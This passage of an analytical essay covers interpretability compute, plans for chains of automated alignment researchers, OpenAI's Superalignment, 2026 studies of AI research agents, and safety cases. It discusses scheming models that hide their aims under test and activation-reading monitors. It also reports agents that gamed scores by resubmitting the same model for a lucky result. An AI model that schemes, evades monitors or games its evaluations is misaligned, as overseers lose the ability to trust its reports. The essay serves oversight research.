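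Auditors can do better than random sampling by using a tool that needs little compute to select tokens for one that needs much more. For example, they could run a probe on every token and pass the most suspicious 0.1% to an NLA. The NLA would then use about half as much compute as running the model, instead of 500 times as much. If the probe flags 90% of the relevant tokens, the auditors lose little, but they never run the NLA on the tokens the probe misses. This makes the method less useful for dangers that nobody has thought to train a probe for. Also running the NLA on some random tokens would cover part of that gap, at least for things that happen often.

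### What laboratories would have to publish

Going by the published figures, interpretability could take anywhere from a fraction of 1% of a model's training compute to many times the training compute, depending on what the developer wants to cover. The figures don't establish how much is enough. To determine that, companies would have to publish how much compute they use for interpretability and what results they get.

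On spending, the most useful figures would be:

- the compute for each kind of work as a share of the subject model's training compute, with final runs separate from trials;
- the number of layers, latents and training tokens behind those figures;
- the cost of running the tools on deployed models as a share of the cost of running the models, and the fraction of tokens they read;
- how much of the work carried over from the previous model.

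The second item would let outsiders tell whether a company that reports a compute share of 0.1% has an efficient method or has examined only a small part of the model, such as one layer out of a hundred.

FVE isn't enough to measure results, given the doubts Gao and colleagues had about their own curve. A company could plant the same flaws in several generations of models and report how many its auditors found with compute budgets of, say, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. If going from 1% to 10% raised the detection rate from 40% to 80%, the extra compute would be worth arguing for. If it raised the rate only to 42%, the company should spend the money on better methods.

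Secrecy is only a partial obstacle to measuring this share. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and removed the units from some of their graphs, for reasons of safety and competition. Gao and colleagues stated their compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, which gives readers the share without revealing either total. Any other developer could report its compute in the same way.

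## What plans for automated alignment research assume

How much interpretability a developer needs depends on how it plans to make later models safe. A leading plan is to have AI models do the alignment research. Each model would then help decide whether people can trust the next one, so a mistake about one model could carry over to all its successors.

### A chain of researchers

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, describe the plan as a sequence of AI agents, each more capable than the last. (They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.) The sequence goes like this:

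1. People establish that the first agent, Agent 0, is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent 1.
3. Together they estimate the probability that Agent 1 is scheming.
4. If the probability is low enough, Agent 1 joins the workforce and helps to assess Agent 2.

Proponents of automated alignment research hope that each successor will be only slightly more capable than the agent assessing it, so that the agent can always do the research needed to align it.

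Interpretability can be used in all three steps. In step 1, people could use it to check the automated researcher. In step 2, it is a subject of research, so the agents could improve the tools before anyone relies on them. In step 3, the researcher could use it to check its successor. Step 1 happens once, with a model that people chose partly because they could check it, while step 3 repeats with every generation and always involves checking the newest model.

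A wrong assessment is hard to undo. If Agent 3 approves a scheming Agent 4, Agent 4 then helps assess Agent 5, and honest agents may never get another chance to correct the mistake. If each generation has a 2% chance of producing a schemer that is approved, the chance of at least one over ten generations is about 18%.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) thinks people should try the plan anyway. He says "we have a real shot", though he sees many ways to fail. In a talk at Anthropic, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he called safe automation basically the key question for solving alignment, because the problem may need more and faster work than people can supply.

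Part of Carlsmith's answer to the problem of trust is to automate empirical research first, because experiments give feedback that people can evaluate. The results could then help with conceptual questions, where it is much harder to tell good work from bad. Interpretability involves both kinds of work. Anyone can rerun an experiment in which an agent suppresses a feature and records what changes. But whether a hundred such results show that a model has no hidden aims is closer to a conceptual question, and step 3 depends on answering it.

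A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately measure capabilities by things like revenue, but they have to judge alignment, and their judgement may be faulty. They can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but perhaps not from a failed attempt to align one.

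### What became of Superalignment

OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team that would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it with vast amounts of compute. According to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the automated researcher had to be trustworthy before anyone used it to solve the rest of the problem.

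To validate its automated alignment researcher, OpenAI planned to automate the search for problematic behaviour and to use automated interpretability to search for "problematic internals". It would then deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment. Auditing games now test methods in much the same way. OpenAI did not say how much of a model's internals it would have to explain.

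OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had already secured, to be used over four years for alignment research in general, with no set share for interpretability. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total compute had grown tenfold by the end of the four years, when its models were largest, the pledge would have equaled only 2% of the new total.

Half a dozen anonymous sources told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never got close to 20%. OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power. One source said that nobody had defined the pledge. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes been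 "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. That is eight months after the deadline it set for Superalignment. The target is an AI researcher, not specifically an alignment researcher. One system might do both jobs, but a company could build it before deciding whether to trust it with alignment research.

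### What automated researchers did in 2026

Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested parts of the plan. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), and had five agents at a time work on one failure in a small open model.

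Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If the model scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method closed half of the gap. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests, so a method that left any one test unimproved scored zero overall. An evaluator also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

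For all ten failures, the top method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the failures, 28 experienced researchers had spent up to eight hours each developing ideas, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

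Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable. After about 60 hours, the stronger model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had optimised the model against that same audit, which covered only the ten failures. The experiment is evidence that a weaker model can help to align a stronger one, as in step 2, though nobody had to rely on Sonnet 5 to decide whether the result was safe.

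Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less well-defined job. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 of model usage, and GPUs to answer each one. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference submissions, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1, and rejected both. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable, and the agents had done all the engineering without help.

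Both questions concerned models' internals. One was whether researchers can break a chatbot's personality into traits and control them by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The agent, which could use the model's activations, tried several signals, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that the model's internals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy.

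An auditor could easily make the same mistake by looking inside a model in six ways, finding no sign of deception, and concluding that no sign exists. An AI reviewer had warned the agent that six hand-designed measures couldn't establish its conclusion. The agents generally responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the research.

The study covered only two questions, too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team disclosed this and published its materials. When it repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw many of the same problems, but it has not yet tested newer models.

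### Why a fix is easier to check than an explanation

The main experiments in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than from the model's ability. Chen and colleagues' agents learned soon after each training run whether a method had worked, and they didn't need to know why. In the other study, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

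Scores can also be misleading, but researchers can correct for that. Suppose an agent tries 150 methods that are all equally good, and chance moves each score by about 3 points. The best of the 150 will look roughly 8 points better than it really is. A fresh test removes this inflation, which is why Chen and colleagues kept one hidden. They flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 submitted methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

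Often no new test can show whether an explanation of a model is correct. Researchers can check whether the explanation predicts what happens when a feature is suppressed, but two different explanations may make the same prediction. The most important claim for safety, that a model has no hidden aim, is especially hard to check because it is negative.

Bowkis and colleagues call such work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. They expect agents to make mistakes on these tasks without intending harm. Because developers train agents on human feedback, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. Later experiments usually expose errors in other fields, but in alignment the developer may already have deployed a dangerous model by then.

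Even so, the quality of a fix depends on the quality of its tests. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Their method can't fix a failure that nobody knows how to measure. It would also be much slower for a failure that appears only after days of work. An agent can fit at most 96 half-hour training runs into 48 hours, but it couldn't finish one five-day trial in that time. The researchers worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities.

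### When explainer and subject share a flaw

Using AI to explain AI can be circular, because people have to trust the explainer model before they can rely on its explanations. If the explainer is as capable as the model it explains, they may first want an explanation of the explainer, and a second copy of the same model can't establish whether the explainer is trustworthy.

This can cause trouble even if the explainer is honest. Suppose a company's training has taught all its models to treat flattery as good manners. If one of them serves as the explainer, it might label the flattery feature "politeness", and a person reading the label would see nothing wrong.

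The problem grows when people combine many results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes ten research papers, each giving evidence that the agent's successor isn't scheming. All ten rest on the same unproven theory of how models behave. Suppose the successor initially had a 10% chance of scheming, and that each paper would clear a scheming model half the time and an honest model every time. Ten clean results would then lower the chance of scheming to about 0.01% if the papers' errors are independent, but only to about 5% if the papers are all right or all wrong together. Someone who assumed independence when the errors were shared would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 500.

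One reply is to use weaker explainers that people already trust, since a model too weak to scheme effectively doesn't need to be explained first. Sonnet 5's work on the early Opus 4.8 is mildly encouraging because Sonnet 5 did useful work despite being less capable, though it was training the model, not explaining it. However, a weaker model from the same company may share the stronger one's blind spots. In the flattery example, both would then call the feature politeness. A model from another company would be a better check, provided the two companies' training data and methods differ enough.

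A better reply is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the explainer. When an NLA produced a possible explanation for why Claude was answering in Russian, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it by searching the training data. People can also rerun an agent's experiments or plant flaws in a model to see whether the agent finds them. To test for shared blind spots, they could plant the same flaw in the explainer and the model it explains. If the explainer then found the flaw much less often than an unaltered explainer did, the difference would measure how much the circularity reduces detection.

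Independent evidence also has to come from people outside the company. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, they would be able to examine a model's alignment during training. That would stop a company from selecting the evidence, but evaluators who relied on the company's AI tools would still be misled by the tools' mistakes.

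Circularity becomes more serious as agents do more of the research, because less of the evidence comes from other sources.

### Which plans need interpretability to keep pace

Suppose interpretability stopped improving today while models continued to advance. Some plans would suffer much more than others:

| Plan | What interpretability contributes | What would happen without further progress |
|---|---|---|
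| Fixing measurable failures | Ideas for training methods | The work would continue, with fewer ideas |
| Monitoring what models do | Classifiers that read activations | Monitoring would continue for as long as retrained classifiers worked |
| Superalignment, as announced in 2023 | A search for problematic internals | Validation would depend more on behaviour |
| A chain of agents up to superintelligence | Evidence that each successor has no hidden aim | The chain would probably become unsafe once models could hide their aims in tests |

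The first two plans only need interpretability to be helpful. To counter jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues' agents combined safety training with edits to a direction in the model's activations that controls whether it refuses a request. Interpretability researchers had described that direction in 2024. The agents could use it without understanding the rest of the model, and tests showed whether the edit had worked.

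OpenAI's monitoring is similar. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers read the model's activations at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. The system adds an estimated 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. Simple classifiers take very little compute, so most of that is presumably for the investigators. The classifiers only need to flag enough of the cases worth investigating, which doesn't require explaining the model.

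A chain of agents is different because it has no fixed end. At first, behaviour can supply most of the evidence about whether the models are aligned. Bowkis and colleagues note that today's misaligned models often state their intentions in their chain of thought or do something obviously deceptive. Later models may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, leaving their internals as one of the few remaining sources of evidence. Interpretability would then have to keep up with each new generation.

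If those who favour partial understanding are right, the agents would need interpretability to answer only a few questions reliably, such as whether the successor is hiding an aim. Bowkis and colleagues also discuss ways to make the agents' research more reliable without reading activations. Developers could train agents on problems with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones, or split a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Neither method has yet solved the problem of combining evidence whose errors are related.

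### Making the next model wait

A developer can also hold a model back until the evidence is good enough, for example by requiring a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries.

OpenAI proposed moving toward safety cases in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that its guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning, but not deployment. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced safety cases as a process, according to its post *Managing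 frontier AI risk* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI wrote that people's ability to understand, align and secure frontier models "must stay ahead" of the models' capabilities.

This isn't a promise that interpretability will keep pace, although it sounds like one. The guidelines let a developer write a safety case based entirely on containment and on how the model behaves in tests. Interpretability becomes essential only if the safety case includes a claim that containment and tests can't support, such as that the model would behave just as well if it knew nobody was watching.

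In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asks the whole industry to slow down. After outside evaluators, he proposes common standards among companies in democratic countries, then wider international coordination. In the sequel, he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it and partly on whether its developers will hold it back when something looks wrong.

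If interpretability progresses slowly, a developer that releases models on a fixed schedule will understand less of each new one, while a developer that waits until it understands each model well enough will face longer and longer delays. Suppose the work of explaining a model grows tenfold with each generation, while interpretive capacity grows fivefold. Each wait is then twice as long as the one before, so if the first takes a month, the sixth takes 32 months. A company might accept the first few delays, but by the sixth it would be under great pressure to lower its standard for understanding a model.

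OpenAI has accepted short delays. In August 2026 it paused some training for two weeks, and Help Net Security reports that it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer while it gathered more evidence of alignment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September. But these pauses followed security incidents, and much of the work during them went into containment and monitoring, so they don't show that a company would wait many months for an explanation.

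It is also unclear whether governments would make companies wait. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's Global Times called the idea an attempt to hold China back. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that moderate delays would be enough. He says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, but that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

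Any rule that holds back a model until it is understood well enough also needs to define "well enough". For example, a company could promise to release a model only after its auditors had found 90% of the flaws that an outside group had planted in copies of it. That would be an imperfect measure of understanding, but outsiders could check whether the company had kept its promise, which they could never do with the 20% pledge.
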